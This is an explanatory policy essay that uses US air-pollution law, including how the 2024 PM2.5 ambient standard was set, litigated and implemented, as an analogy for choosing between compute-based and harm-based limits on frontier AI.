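# Ambient standards versus emission limits for frontier AI: regulating harm in use or inputs to training

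## Where a limit can be placed between a cause and a harm

United States law limits air pollution in two ways. It sets ambient standards, ceilings on how much of a pollutant the outdoor air may contain, whoever put it there. It also sets emission limits, ceilings on how much a single source, such as a power plant or a car, may release. An ambient standard defines the air quality the public should get but leaves open who has to cut what. Emission limits specify what each firm must do, but the air in a valley can still be bad when every firm complies, if there are enough of them.

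Regulators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, could set a level of harm from models in use that society will accept, then work out what companies must do to stay within it. Or they could limit what each company does, most obviously the amount of computation it uses to build a model. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, described roughly this choice in 2024 when he vetoed a state AI safety bill, asking whether regulation should be based on the cost and number of computations needed to build a model or on the system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quotes the remark and disagrees with its general point, arguing that rules without a computation threshold would apply to start-ups as well as giants.

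The choice has become more pressing in the second half of 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for "pacing" AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take this to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In September, he had suggested that legislation could either limit the computation companies spend on making AI more capable or block models that reach certain capabilities without matching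 safeguards. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that he now prefers the second method. Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, so legislators may soon have to decide where to put the limit.

### The chain in air pollution

Pollution harms people in steps. A plant burns fuel, and its smokestack releases gases and particles. These mix with emissions from other sources to produce the concentration of pollutants in the air people breathe, and some of those people fall ill. US law has a limit, or something close to one, at each step. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2022), a summary of the main federal statute, contains an example of each.

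Input limits cap what goes into a process, such as the sulphur in fuel. Federal rules cut the sulphur content of gasoline by more than 90 per cent from 2004, and a later rule cut the sulphur allowed in highway diesel by 97 per cent. The gasoline limit was meant to support the limit on exhaust, because cleaner fuel allowed carmakers to use more effective emission controls.

Limits on smokestacks and exhaust pipes come mainly from three parts of the Act. Section 111 covers new industrial plants such as power stations and steel mills, section 112 covers sources of 187 hazardous pollutants, and section 202 covers new motor vehicles. Many of these limits are technology-based, meaning they are based on what good equipment achieves rather than on a health target. Under section 111, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks for the best system of emission reduction that has been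 adequately demonstrated, taking cost into account.

Section 109 requires EPA to set National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS), which limit the concentration in outdoor air of harmful pollutants that come from numerous or diverse sources. The limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. There are standards for six pollutants or groups of pollutants, including PM2.5 (fine particles up to 2.5 micrometres across), for which EPA lowered the annual level to 9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2024. Compliance is judged by region rather than by factory, so section 110 makes the states write plans that set requirements for particular sources in order to meet the standards.

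Illness is the hardest point at which to set a limit, because a law cannot require people to stay healthy. The closest equivalent is the rule on residual risk, the risk that remains after sources have met their technology-based limits. If a source of a cancer-causing pollutant still adds more than one in a million to the most exposed person's cancer risk, section 112 requires EPA to issue a further standard, which limits emissions rather than illness itself.

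A limit placed late in the chain is close to the harm people care about, but that also makes it hard to tell who caused a breach. Sources do not emit ozone directly, for example. It forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, so a state with too much ozone has to reduce those pollutants, which come from cars, refineries and many other sources.

### The matching chain for AI

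*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an AI model as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement. In training, a computer exposes the model to a great deal of data and adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. One Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a US executive order of 2023, since revoked.

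Most of the computation has traditionally gone into a long first stage called pre-training. Developers then adjust the model through fine-tuning on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training favours those that score well. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Deployment is putting the model to use, whether the users are the public or the developer's own staff.

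*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the quantities that an AI rule might refer to and identifies when each can first be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for that compute. Test results are available only once the model exists, and effects on the public can be measured only after deployment. The comparison with the air chain is as follows.

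| Link | Air pollution | Limit in US air law | AI counterpart | First measurable for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Fuel | Sulphur content of gasoline and diesel | Training inputs, above all training compute | Before training, as an estimate |
| Release from one source | Smoke and exhaust | Emission limits (sections 111, 112 and 202) | What the model does, with its safeguards in place | After training, in tests |
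| Shared surroundings | Concentration in outdoor air | NAAQS (section 109) | People's contact with AI and its effects; no agreed unit | After deployment |
| Harm | Illness | Residual risk rule (section 112) | Harm across the population | After deployment |

A limit on training compute is more like a limit on a factory's fuel than a limit on its emissions, because compute is an input that has not yet reached anybody, while emissions have already left the stack. Training limits are usually paired with emission limits because both fall on one company and apply before anyone has counted the victims. That pairing leaves out a step between compute and harm, which is the behaviour of the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues come close to making it when they compare a compute-based rule to a Clean Air Act programme that requires permits for facilities emitting more than 100 or 250 tons of pollutant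 a year.

The skipped link matters because two power stations can burn the same coal and release very different amounts of sulphur dioxide if only one has a scrubber. Similarly, how easily someone could use a model for hacking or to make a bioweapon depends largely on the developers' safeguards and testing, as Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei sells models and has an obvious interest in a regime that gives credit for safeguards, but there is other support for the point. Heim and Koessler, who favour using compute in regulation, call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, though fine-tuning typically used about one per cent as much computation as pre-training.

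Those figures are from 2024, and the connection has weakened since. Reinforcement learning and the computation spent at inference have both grown in relative importance, and letting a model work longer on a problem at inference can produce better answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the early reliance on pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the main compute rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none of them covers inference.

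A further difference counts against a strict limit on compute. Sulphur is an impurity, and a lorry still runs on diesel without it, whereas a rule that allows less compute reduces a model's useful abilities along with its dangerous ones. A rule on training data, such as one that kept certain material on pathogens out of the training set, would be closer to low-sulphur fuel. But outsiders would struggle to check such a rule. Bommasani and colleagues note that even the size of a training data set may be entirely unobservable from outside.

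One advantage of compute is that it can be counted. Cloud companies can confirm how much a customer used without seeing trade secrets, and a regulator can know roughly what to expect before a model exists. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) attributes much of compute's appeal in policy to this legibility, and criticizes AI security policy for defining the frontier by training FLOP, cluster size and chip performance instead of by observed effects in real operations. The criticism is fair, but those effects can be observed only after deployment, and a developer that first learns then that its model falls under a rule cannot change how it handled the training data.

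The third row of the table is hard to apply to AI. An ambient air standard limits the concentration of a pollutant, which instruments can measure before anyone becomes ill. AI has no equivalent measurement. The best candidate is ambient exposure, which *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows from air pollution research and distinguishes from personal exposure, a person's own use of a chatbot. Ambient exposure reaches people whether or not they use AI, as when an algorithm ranks their news, decides their insurance claim or sets their place in an emergency department queue. The concept is useful, but it has many dimensions and no unit comparable to micrograms per cubic metre. Until somebody finds one, an ambient standard for AI would have to use the next row of the table and limit harm itself, such as annual losses from AI-assisted fraud.

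### Thresholds and caps

A rule can set an amount of training compute as either a threshold or a cap. A compute threshold is the amount above which duties begin, such as testing a model or reporting it to a regulator. A company may exceed the threshold if it then carries out those duties. A compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed.

Air law uses both thresholds and caps. The 100 or 250 tons a year that bring a facility into the permit programme are a threshold. The one-in-a-million cancer risk is also a threshold, because it requires EPA to write a standard but does not by itself forbid anything. The sulphur limit for diesel is a cap, because fuel that exceeds it is illegal to sell for highway use.

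The compute figures in the EU's AI Act and in the 2023 US order are thresholds. Heim and Koessler describe the proper role of such a figure as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny, after which tests of the model should help decide what precautions it needs. This takes some of the sting out of the objection that compute is a poor guide to risk. If a harmless model crosses a threshold, its developer pays for some tests and paperwork. If the same model runs into a cap, nobody gets to use it. A crude measure may be good enough for the first purpose and not for the second. (A dangerous model that needed little compute would slip under either.)

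*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three ways to slow AI development: limits on inputs such as compute, "safety gates" that a developer must pass before going further, and "speed limits" on how much progress may happen in a given time. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but also finds them fairly easy to game. An input limit could apply to a single training run or to all the compute a company uses for research, leaving the rest free for serving customers.

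The "capability thresholds" that Amodei now prefers are, despite their name, conditional prohibitions, because a model that reached one without adequate safeguards could not proceed. They sit at the second link, on what the model can do. Anthropic's 14-day wait instead restricts one use of a finished model inside the company, which is building the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because companies use their best systems to speed up the research that leads to later products. So the AI chain can loop back on itself, unlike the air chain.

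### Where the analogy is weakest

People need no exposure to PM2.5, and both sides of the debate over its limits agree that less is healthier. They disagree about how low to go and at what cost. AI is different, as Parikh and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss the limits of the approach they borrow. Exposure to AI may help, harm or do both, and the relation between dose and response may not run in one direction, with benefits at moderate levels of use and harms at the extremes. A chatbot that helps one patient understand a diagnosis may foster dependence in a lonely teenager. It therefore makes more sense to limit harm than to limit the amount of AI in people's lives, but someone then has to separate the harm from the help, often in the same product.

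The harms also differ in kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. AI law could try setting a separate standard for each harm, as air law does for its six pollutants. But a monitor can find both carbon monoxide and lead in samples of air, while no common sample would reveal both a bioterrorism plot and a wave of redundancies.

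Finally, a model's behaviour often depends on several parties, whereas a smokestack has one owner. One company develops the model, another builds it into a product, and a third party uses the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that deployers, who are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs, and that users know best what they will do with it but may know least about how it fails. None of them sees the whole chain from development to use. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, it is not obvious which company is the source, and the developer may never hear about the case.

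## How a US ambient air standard is set and revised

An ambient standard is a number, and lawyers have fought over the one for PM2.5 for most of six years. One EPA Administrator (the head of the agency) kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in 2020, another cut it to 9 in 2024, and a third asked a court to throw out the cut.

The D.C. Circuit, the only federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air standards, refused in June 2026. Its opinion in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) explains why and is also a good short guide to the procedure.

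### From a list to a number

Section 108 of the Clean Air Act begins the process by requiring the EPA Administrator to publish a list of air pollutants and revise it from time to time. A pollutant belongs on the list if it "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (the Act, quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*). Six pollutants now have standards: carbon monoxide, lead, ozone, nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide and particulate matter, the official term for soot, dust and other airborne particles (Vargas 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

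EPA must then publish "air quality criteria" for each listed pollutant. These summarize the science and contain no limits. They must reflect the latest knowledge about every identifiable effect of the pollutant on health or welfare, at varying amounts in the air. As far as practicable, they also cover weather conditions and other pollutants that could change those effects. EPA publishes the criteria in a long document called an Integrated Science Assessment.

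When the EPA Administrator issues criteria for a pollutant, he or she must propose standards for it at the same time. EPA issues the final standards after taking public comment. Each pollutant has a primary standard to protect health and a secondary standard to protect welfare, which includes crops and visibility. The dispute over PM2.5 concerns a primary standard.

A panel of outside experts, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), reviews the criteria and standards every five years and recommends changes. Its advice is due about a year before the Administrator's deadline. The Administrator may depart from the advice but must publish reasons for any important difference. The committee's advice can therefore make a poorly supported decision hard to defend in court.

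The Administrator then chooses the standard. Section 109 requires a level that is "requisite to protect the public health" while allowing "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the leading case on these standards, the Supreme Court took "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor laxer than necessary to protect health. The margin of safety is meant to cover harms that are still scientifically uncertain.

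Both phrases leave room for discretion, and the Act gives the choice to the "judgment" of the Administrator. Judges review whether the Administrator considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation, not whether 9 is the right number. On scientific data, they show what the D.C. Circuit calls "an extreme degree of deference", so two different numbers can both be lawful on the same evidence.

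Finally, the Act requires EPA to complete a "thorough review" of all the criteria and standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and to revise them as appropriate. According to the court, the purpose is to force the agency to act so that the standards do not fall too far behind the science.

EPA has never met the five-year review schedule for PM2.5. It set the first annual standard in 1997, at 15 µg/m³, and kept that level in 2006, but the D.C. Circuit sent the 2006 decision back in 2009. EPA lowered the level to 12 in 2013 and completed its next regular review in December 2020, more than seven years later. The old level stays in force when a review is late, so delay favours those who prefer it. Even a five-year cycle that ran on time would be too slow for an AI regulator, because reinforcement learning and inference have weakened the 2023 compute threshold in about three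 years.

### The four parts of a standard

The figure of 9 micrograms is only the level, one of the four parts of a complete standard. The other three are the indicator, the averaging time and the form.

The indicator is what the instruments measure. For PM2.5 it is the total mass of the particles, whatever they are made of, so a microgram of diesel soot counts the same as a microgram of wood smoke. This is a simplification, because the mixture and possibly its effects vary across the country. A court can also reject the choice of indicator. When EPA first regulated PM2.5, it kept PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, as its measure of coarser dust. PM10 includes PM2.5, so EPA risked regulating the fine particles twice, and in 1999 the court rejected the arrangement because EPA had not explained it. The court accepted the same indicator after EPA gave an explanation.

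The averaging time is the period over which EPA averages the readings. PM2.5 has an annual primary standard and a 24-hour one, because a city's air can be acceptable on average and still be very polluted on some days. The form is the statistic that EPA compares with the limit. Vargas explains that the annual standard uses the annual mean averaged over three years. The level is the limit, which the 2024 rule lowered from 12.0 to 9.0. JD Supra, a legal publishing site, gives these figures to one decimal place. If the limit were a whole number, an average of 9.2 would round down to 9 and meet the standard.

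Suppose a monitor records annual means of 9.6, 9.1 and 8.9 in three successive years. The calculation is

(9.6 + 9.1 + 8.9) / 3 = 27.6 / 3 = 9.2

which is above 9.0, so the area fails. It fails even though its air improved every year and was below the limit in the latest one. If the next year comes in at 8.7, the 9.6 drops out of the sum, the average falls to 8.9 and the area passes.

An area with annual means of 10.2, 8.3 and 8.2 also averages 8.9, so it passes, even though its first year was worse than any in the first example. Averaging over three years means that an area can pass despite an occasional bad year, but also that an area whose air improves may have to wait before it passes. If EPA used the worst single year instead, the same 9.0 limit would be much stricter.

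Anyone proposing an ambient standard for AI would have to make these choices too. Someone setting a limit on annual losses from AI-assisted fraud, for example, would need to define which losses count and decide whether one very bad year is a breach.

### Why 12 became 9

The Kentucky Attorney General cites EPA figures showing that the national average for PM2.5 fell from 13.5 to 7.6 micrograms per cubic meter in the first two decades of the century. By 2020 most places were already below the limit of 12, and EPA had to decide whether the air there was still making people ill.

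The evidence came mainly from epidemiological studies, which compare rates of death and illness in large populations that breathe different amounts of the pollutant. Each study reports the average concentration its subjects breathed. Confidence in the result is highest near that average, which is roughly where the study has the most data, and weaker at lower concentrations, but the average is not the level at which harm begins.

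In the 2020 review, CASAC could not agree on whether to keep the limit at 12. Some members wanted to keep it because they saw substantial uncertainty in the link between PM2.5 and death or serious illness. Others wanted a lower limit, citing studies that found an association in areas where the long-term average was already below 12, and studies where the association persisted after researchers excluded all exposures above 12.

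The Administrator sided with the members who wanted to keep the standard at 12, and was wary of comparing any one study's mean directly with it. The average of the study means was 13.5, which suggested that 12 was low enough.

President Biden took office a month later, and in June 2021 EPA announced that it would reconsider. In May 2022 it published a supplement to its 2019 scientific assessment, covering selected studies that had appeared since, rather than starting a new one. CASAC, most of whose members were new, agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. A majority recommended a level between 8 and 10, while a minority thought 10 to 11 would be adequate.

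In the 2024 rule, the new Administrator chose 9, the middle of the majority's range. This was somewhat below 9.3, the lowest mean among the key American studies, which the Administrator relied on instead of the average of the study means. The Administrator also gave weight to studies that combine monitor readings with modelled estimates of pollution, and regarded these as an advance.

The D.C. Circuit and the Kentucky Attorney General differ on how much of this science was new. The court emphasized the new studies, several of which did more to rule out other explanations for the illness. It also noted that two members sat on both committees, and that one of them had favoured 12 the first time but changed position after seeing the later evidence. The Attorney General counts only two new studies based on ground monitors, one of them with a mean below 12, and argues that EPA faced the same uncertainties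 as before and simply gave them less weight.

Both accounts are partly right. The study with the mean of 9.3 was new, and the argument for 9 would have been much weaker without it. But one more study would probably not have moved an average of 13.5 very far. The cut also depended on a decision to go by the lowest mean, and no study could have settled whether that was the right choice. The committee's unanimity is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because the Administrator appoints the members.

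Industry groups asked why the standard was not set at 10, which both wings of the committee could have accepted. They had a reasonable argument, based on EPA's own analysis. The dirtiest monitor in an area usually reads higher than the area's average, so a limit 15 to 18 per cent above a study's mean would still generally keep people's exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. For a study mean of 9.3, that limit would be 10.7 to 11.0. The Administrator replied that people living where the air is worst should also breathe less than 9.3, so the disagreement between 9 and 10 was partly about whether to protect the typical resident or those in the most polluted places. The court found the Administrator's approach permissible, while accepting that the evidence could have supported numbers other than 9.

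### Pollutants with no known safe concentration

There is no known safe concentration of PM2.5 or ozone, so EPA cannot set a standard just by finding a threshold and subtracting a safety margin. In *Whitman* the Supreme Court called them "nonthreshold" pollutants, which do some harm at any concentration above zero, and concluded that EPA has to make "judgments of degree".

The only level with no risk is therefore zero. Nobody proposes that level, and it could not be achieved, partly because of wildland fires, which EPA concluded in 2022 were the source of 44 per cent of PM2.5. Any other level would allow some illness, and section 109 does not specify how much is acceptable. Justice Breyer wrote in a separate opinion in *Whitman* that the Act "does not require the EPA to eliminate every health risk, however slight". That principle is sensible, but it does not help anyone choose between 9 and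 10 micrograms per cubic metre.

In practice, EPA sets the standard near the level below which there is little evidence of harm. In 2013 it had studies reporting harm from fine particles at mean concentrations between 12.8 and 14.8 micrograms per cubic meter, and it chose 12. In 2024 the lowest mean in the key studies was 9.3, and it chose 9. The court has upheld this method several times. The method is attractive because the Administrator never has to announce an acceptable number of deaths, unlike Congress, which wrote a cancer risk of one in a million into section 112.

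As the air gets cleaner, new studies will tend to report lower mean pollution levels. If they still find an association with illness, this method will lower the limit, even if nobody has become less willing to tolerate risk. The Kentucky Attorney General objects that each reduction rests on more uncertain evidence and costs more to achieve. But if people are still falling ill at 9.3, it is hard to see why a health law should leave them unprotected because the previous limit was 12.

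A ceiling on AI-assisted fraud would face the same difficulty, because no amount of fraud is harmless. But an AI regulator could not yet use EPA's method, which requires many comparable studies that measure exposure in the same unit.

### Revising a standard between reviews

Twenty-five states, led by Kentucky and West Virginia, challenged the 2024 rule along with industry groups. Sixteen other states intervened to defend it. EPA also defended the rule until the administration changed, then asked the court in November 2025 to strike it down. Vargas sees this as part of a pattern in which the Trump administration asks courts to cancel rules it dislikes, avoiding the slower process of proposing a replacement and taking public comment. The three judges unanimously refused EPA's request. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (Daly, 2026) describes the decision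 as a setback for the administration's deregulatory agenda.

The main dispute was about two sentences, the first of which requires a thorough review every five years. The second allows the Administrator to "review and revise" criteria or issue new standards "earlier or more frequently". EPA admitted it had not done a thorough review before the 2024 rule. The challengers, with EPA now on their side, argued that the second sentence changes only the timing, so an early revision needs the same thorough review as a regular one.

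The court disagreed. The word "thorough" appears in the first sentence but not the second, and judges presume that Congress omits such a word deliberately. The power to revise a standard also comes from a different provision, which Congress passed in 1970, seven years before it added the five-yearly review. And if EPA had to re-examine everything to change one number, it could not respond promptly to new findings. An early revision must still satisfy the health test and rest on reasoned grounds, and it does not excuse EPA from the next regular review.

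The Kentucky Attorney General replies that these safeguards are weak and that one Administrator can quickly reverse another without much change in the facts. The states see the 2024 rule as such a reversal. They add that the court has never struck down the tightening of a primary standard as substantively unreasonable. This is a serious worry, because if courts defer to whatever the Administrator concludes about the science, the thorough review is one of the few things that slow a change of policy.

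Administrations of either party can use this shortcut, however. Brittany Pemberton of the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the ruling affects what EPA can do now, since the agency had wanted to reconsider the standard and has learned that an early review need not be thorough. The present Administrator could try to raise the limit the same way, but would have to justify the change on health grounds and answer the evidence that supported the limit of 9.

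The trade-off between up-to-date rules and stable ones would be sharper for AI. A regulator that could not revise its rules early would soon be enforcing obsolete ones, but a company would find it harder to plan a data centre if the required safety level changed with each election.

### Leaving cost out

The challengers also argued that EPA should have considered cost and attainability, meaning whether areas can meet the standard. The Supreme Court had already ruled out most of this argument in *Whitman*, which held that section 109 "unambiguously bars cost considerations from the NAAQS-setting process".

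The challengers then argued more narrowly that even if cost could not affect the level of the standard, it could affect EPA's earlier decision about whether to revise it. They relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the words "appropriate and necessary", in another part of the Act, required EPA to consider cost. Section 109 also uses "appropriate", but it ties the word to the protection of health, and Justice Scalia, who wrote both *Michigan* and the Court's earlier opinion on section 109, had distinguished the two provisions. The D.C. Circuit added that considering cost at either stage would have the same effect. This seems right, because if cost could stop EPA from changing a level of 12, it would determine the level.

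A more philosophical objection is that the bar on considering cost is a fiction. No concentration of PM2.5 is safe, yet the limit is above zero, so something other than health must keep the Administrator from lowering it further, and cost is the obvious candidate. An Administrator who privately thinks a limit of 8 would be ruinous cannot write that in the rule, but can write that the evidence below 9 is too uncertain, and a court will defer to that judgment. The states made a version of this argument to the D.C. Circuit, combining the point about pollutants with no safe level with a passage from Justice Breyer about not driving industry to ruin. The judges answered that Breyer, too, had agreed that EPA may not consider cost when it sets a standard.

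That settles the legal argument but not the suspicion. The courts' answer to the suspicion is that cost can be considered later, when governments put the standard into effect. The Act requires CASAC to advise on the economic and social effects of different ways of meeting a standard. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court explained that this advice is meant to help the states, which have the main job of implementing the standards, and has no bearing on the level. The appeals court said the same of attainability in *Murray Energy v. EPA* (2019). Congress knew that some states might fail and allowed EPA to relax enforcement case by case, so the agency may consider attainability "during enforcement, not when setting standards". If a standard is unaffordable, the result should therefore be late compliance rather than a looser official judgment of what is healthy.

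This doesn't prove that Administrators ignore cost, and it would be surprising if they all did. But the ban on considering cost is useful even if they sometimes break it, because an Administrator has to give reasons about health, and outsiders can check those reasons against the studies. The ban also covers savings. News From The States reports that EPA expected the 2024 rule to avert thousands of early deaths and, by 2032, billions of dollars in health costs. The Administrator could count the avoided deaths in favour of a standard of 9 micrograms per cubic metre, but not the money saved.

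Telling those who pay for a new standard that they can object at a later stage is less convincing if their costs begin as soon as the standard changes. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, new permits had to meet the lower limit immediately, and states together spent millions of dollars and thousands of staff hours just proposing which areas pass and which fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led the industry challenge, adds that more than 84 per cent of particulate emissions now come from diffuse sources such as wildfires, construction and road dust, which states and regions find hard to control. That may be true of wildfires, but states can do something about construction sites.

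### The petitions to the Supreme Court

On 28 August 2026, the industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The states filed their petition, number 26-277, on 2 September (Knowles and Abufarha 2026, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA*). The states and the industry groups both ask whether an early revision needs a thorough review, and both seek a role for cost when EPA decides to start one. Kentucky asks whether the Act forbids EPA to consider cost at that point, while the Chamber asks whether EPA must consider it. Neither directly asks the justices to overrule *Whitman*.

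The federal government has filed a brief supporting the challengers, so only the states and health groups that intervened are defending the EPA rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed its petition as pending in late November 2026, and the limit remains 9.0. If the justices decline to hear the case, the ruling will bind later Administrators of either party, because no other appeals court can rule differently.

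## How an ambient air level becomes limits on individual polluters

The limit of 9.0 applies to the air over a place, not to any particular factory. Before emissions fall, EPA decides which places fail to meet the limit, the states decide who will cut what, and a permit or state rule then requires a particular plant to make the cut. Limits set directly on sources skip most of these steps.

### Monitors and the map

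State, local and tribal agencies own and run most of the country's air monitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Air Quality and Wildland Fire Smoke Forecasting*. Of the thousands of monitoring sites, only about 1,500 measure fine particles. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so many have no such monitor. A local agency also has some reason not to monitor too closely, since a high reading creates a lot of work for it. As a check, EPA reviews the network every year and must approve any changes, according to an EPA briefing paper (2025).

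EPA uses the readings to sort the country into areas that meet the standard ("attainment"), areas that fail it ("nonattainment") and areas with too little data to tell. States first recommend designations, and EPA has two years from issuing a standard to make the final ones. According to EPA's *Implementing the Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024), a nonattainment area includes the places where monitors show pollution above the standard and any nearby places whose emissions contribute to it. A suburb with clean air can therefore be included if its power station is upwind of the city.

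States can also ask EPA to exclude readings from days when wildfire smoke or another exceptional event raised pollution levels. This is fair to the state, which cannot control emissions from a wildfire, but it means that an area can officially meet the standard even though the air its residents breathe exceeds the limit.

### State plans and permits

A state with an area that fails the standard has 18 months from the designation to send EPA a state implementation plan, which sets out how the area will meet the standard and by when. The plan has to require existing plants to use "reasonably available" controls. It also has to achieve what the U.S. Code calls "reasonable further progress", meaning annual cuts in emissions until the deadline. Once EPA approves a plan, its provisions become enforceable under federal law. If a state sends no plan, or EPA rejects the one it sends, EPA has to write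 one itself within two years.

New plants face different rules from existing ones. Where the air meets the standard, a company that wants to build a large new plant must use modelling to show that its emissions will not cause or contribute to a violation. This duty took effect 60 days after EPA published the 2024 rule, long before any designation. Business groups warned that it would block construction. EPA replied that after the previous tightening, in 2012, more than 50 large projects found affordable controls and got their permits within two years. This is somewhat reassuring, but EPA did not say how many companies gave up or built elsewhere.

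A large new source faces stricter conditions where the air doesn't meet the standard, and EPA's *Nonattainment NSR Basic Information* lists two main ones. The source must meet the lowest achievable emission rate, which is the strictest limit that any state's plan sets for that kind of plant or that any such plant has achieved in practice, whichever is lower. It must also obtain offsets, which are cuts in emissions, usually at existing plants nearby, that more than cancel out what the new plant will add. Offsets let a polluted area's economy keep growing while its air improves, and existing plants can sell them.

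### Dividing the cut among sources

The hardest part of a state plan is deciding who cuts what. A simple model of the air at one monitor is

c = b + Σ tᵢeᵢ

where c is the concentration at the monitor and b is the background, meaning pollution that the area's own sources did not cause. The term eᵢ is what source i emits, in tons a year, and tᵢ is how much each of those tons adds at the monitor. The value of t depends on the wind, the terrain, the height of the chimney and the distance.

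Take an invented town with a background of 4 micrograms per cubic metre and three sources. A power station emits 2,000 tons a year from a tall chimney, and each ton adds 0.002, so it contributes 4. A steel mill emits 500 tons at 0.004 a ton and contributes 2. A lorry depot emits only 250 tons, but at street level and close to the monitor, so each ton adds 0.006 and the depot contributes 1.5. The total is

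c = 4 + 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 11.5

The target is 9, so the town's level has to fall by 2.5. The state can't control the background, so the three sources' combined contribution has to fall from 7.5 to 5, a cut of one third.

The obvious rule, that every polluter cuts by a third, can cost more than necessary. Suppose that removing one microgram costs $3 million a year at the power station, $6 million at the depot and $12 million at the steel mill, and that the power station can remove at most half of its emissions. The cheapest plan is to cut the power station's emissions by half, get the rest of the reduction from the depot and require no cuts from the mill.

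| Source | Adds now | Equal cut | Annual cost | Cheapest cut | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 4.0 | 1.33 | $4m | 2.0 | $6m |
| Steel mill | 2.0 | 0.67 | $8m | 0 | $0 |
| Lorry depot | 1.5 | 0.50 | $3m | 0.5 | $3m |
| Total | 7.5 | 2.50 | $15m | 2.5 | $9m |

Both plans bring the monitor's reading to 9.0, and the second costs 40 per cent less. Regulators consider cost at this stage, as the Supreme Court said in *Whitman* that they should.

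To find the cheaper plan, however, the state needs three values of t and three cost estimates, and the companies know their own costs much better than the state does. The mill's owners have good reason to exaggerate theirs. The power station's owners will ask why they should pay 50% more than under the equal cut while the mill pays nothing. People who live beside the mill may also ask why it pays nothing, because the plan cleans the air at the monitor but not necessarily on their street.

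If more smoke blows in and the background b rises to 5, the three sources' contribution has to fall to 4, a cut of 47 per cent, even though their own emissions haven't changed. The model also oversimplifies by treating each source's contribution as separate, because some PM2.5 forms in the air from gases that react with one another.

The same equation shows that a limit on sources alone can be too weak in one place and stricter than necessary in another. Suppose a national rule makes every plant cut emissions by 20 per cent. The town's three plants all comply, but the monitor reads 10 and the town still fails the ambient standard. In a village with a background of 4, a small mill adding 1 would have to make the same cut, although the air there was already far below the standard.

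A ceiling on harm from AI would need its own version of this equation before it could bind any company. Somebody would have to estimate t, the amount of fraud or cyberattacks each model adds, and b, the amount that would have happened anyway.

### Twelve years from evidence to compliance

This process is slow even when everyone meets the deadlines. EPA reopened the PM2.5 standard in 2021 in response to newer studies and issued the level of 9 in February 2024. Designations were due two years later. Failing areas would then have had until 31 December 2032 to comply, according to the State of Indiana. That is more than eleven years after EPA reopened the standard.

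EPA did not keep to the schedule. To finish by February 2026, it had to notify states by 9 October 2025 of any changes to their recommendations, but the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester complained in its *PM2.5 Letter to EPA on Area Designations* (2026) that EPA had apparently sent no such notices. By then EPA was asking the D.C. Circuit to strike down the standard, so it had little reason to hurry. Ten states, the District of Columbia, New York City and the Texas county that contains Houston sued in April 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). They argued in the State of California's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that nobody can fully implement the standard until EPA makes the designations.

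On 17 July 2026, a federal judge in California agreed that EPA had broken the law and ordered it to publish the final designations by 6 February 2027. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that 17 health and environmental groups had also sued. According to EPA's *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*, the agency announced its intended designations on 2 October. That was a week before the deadline for giving states the required 120 days' notice.

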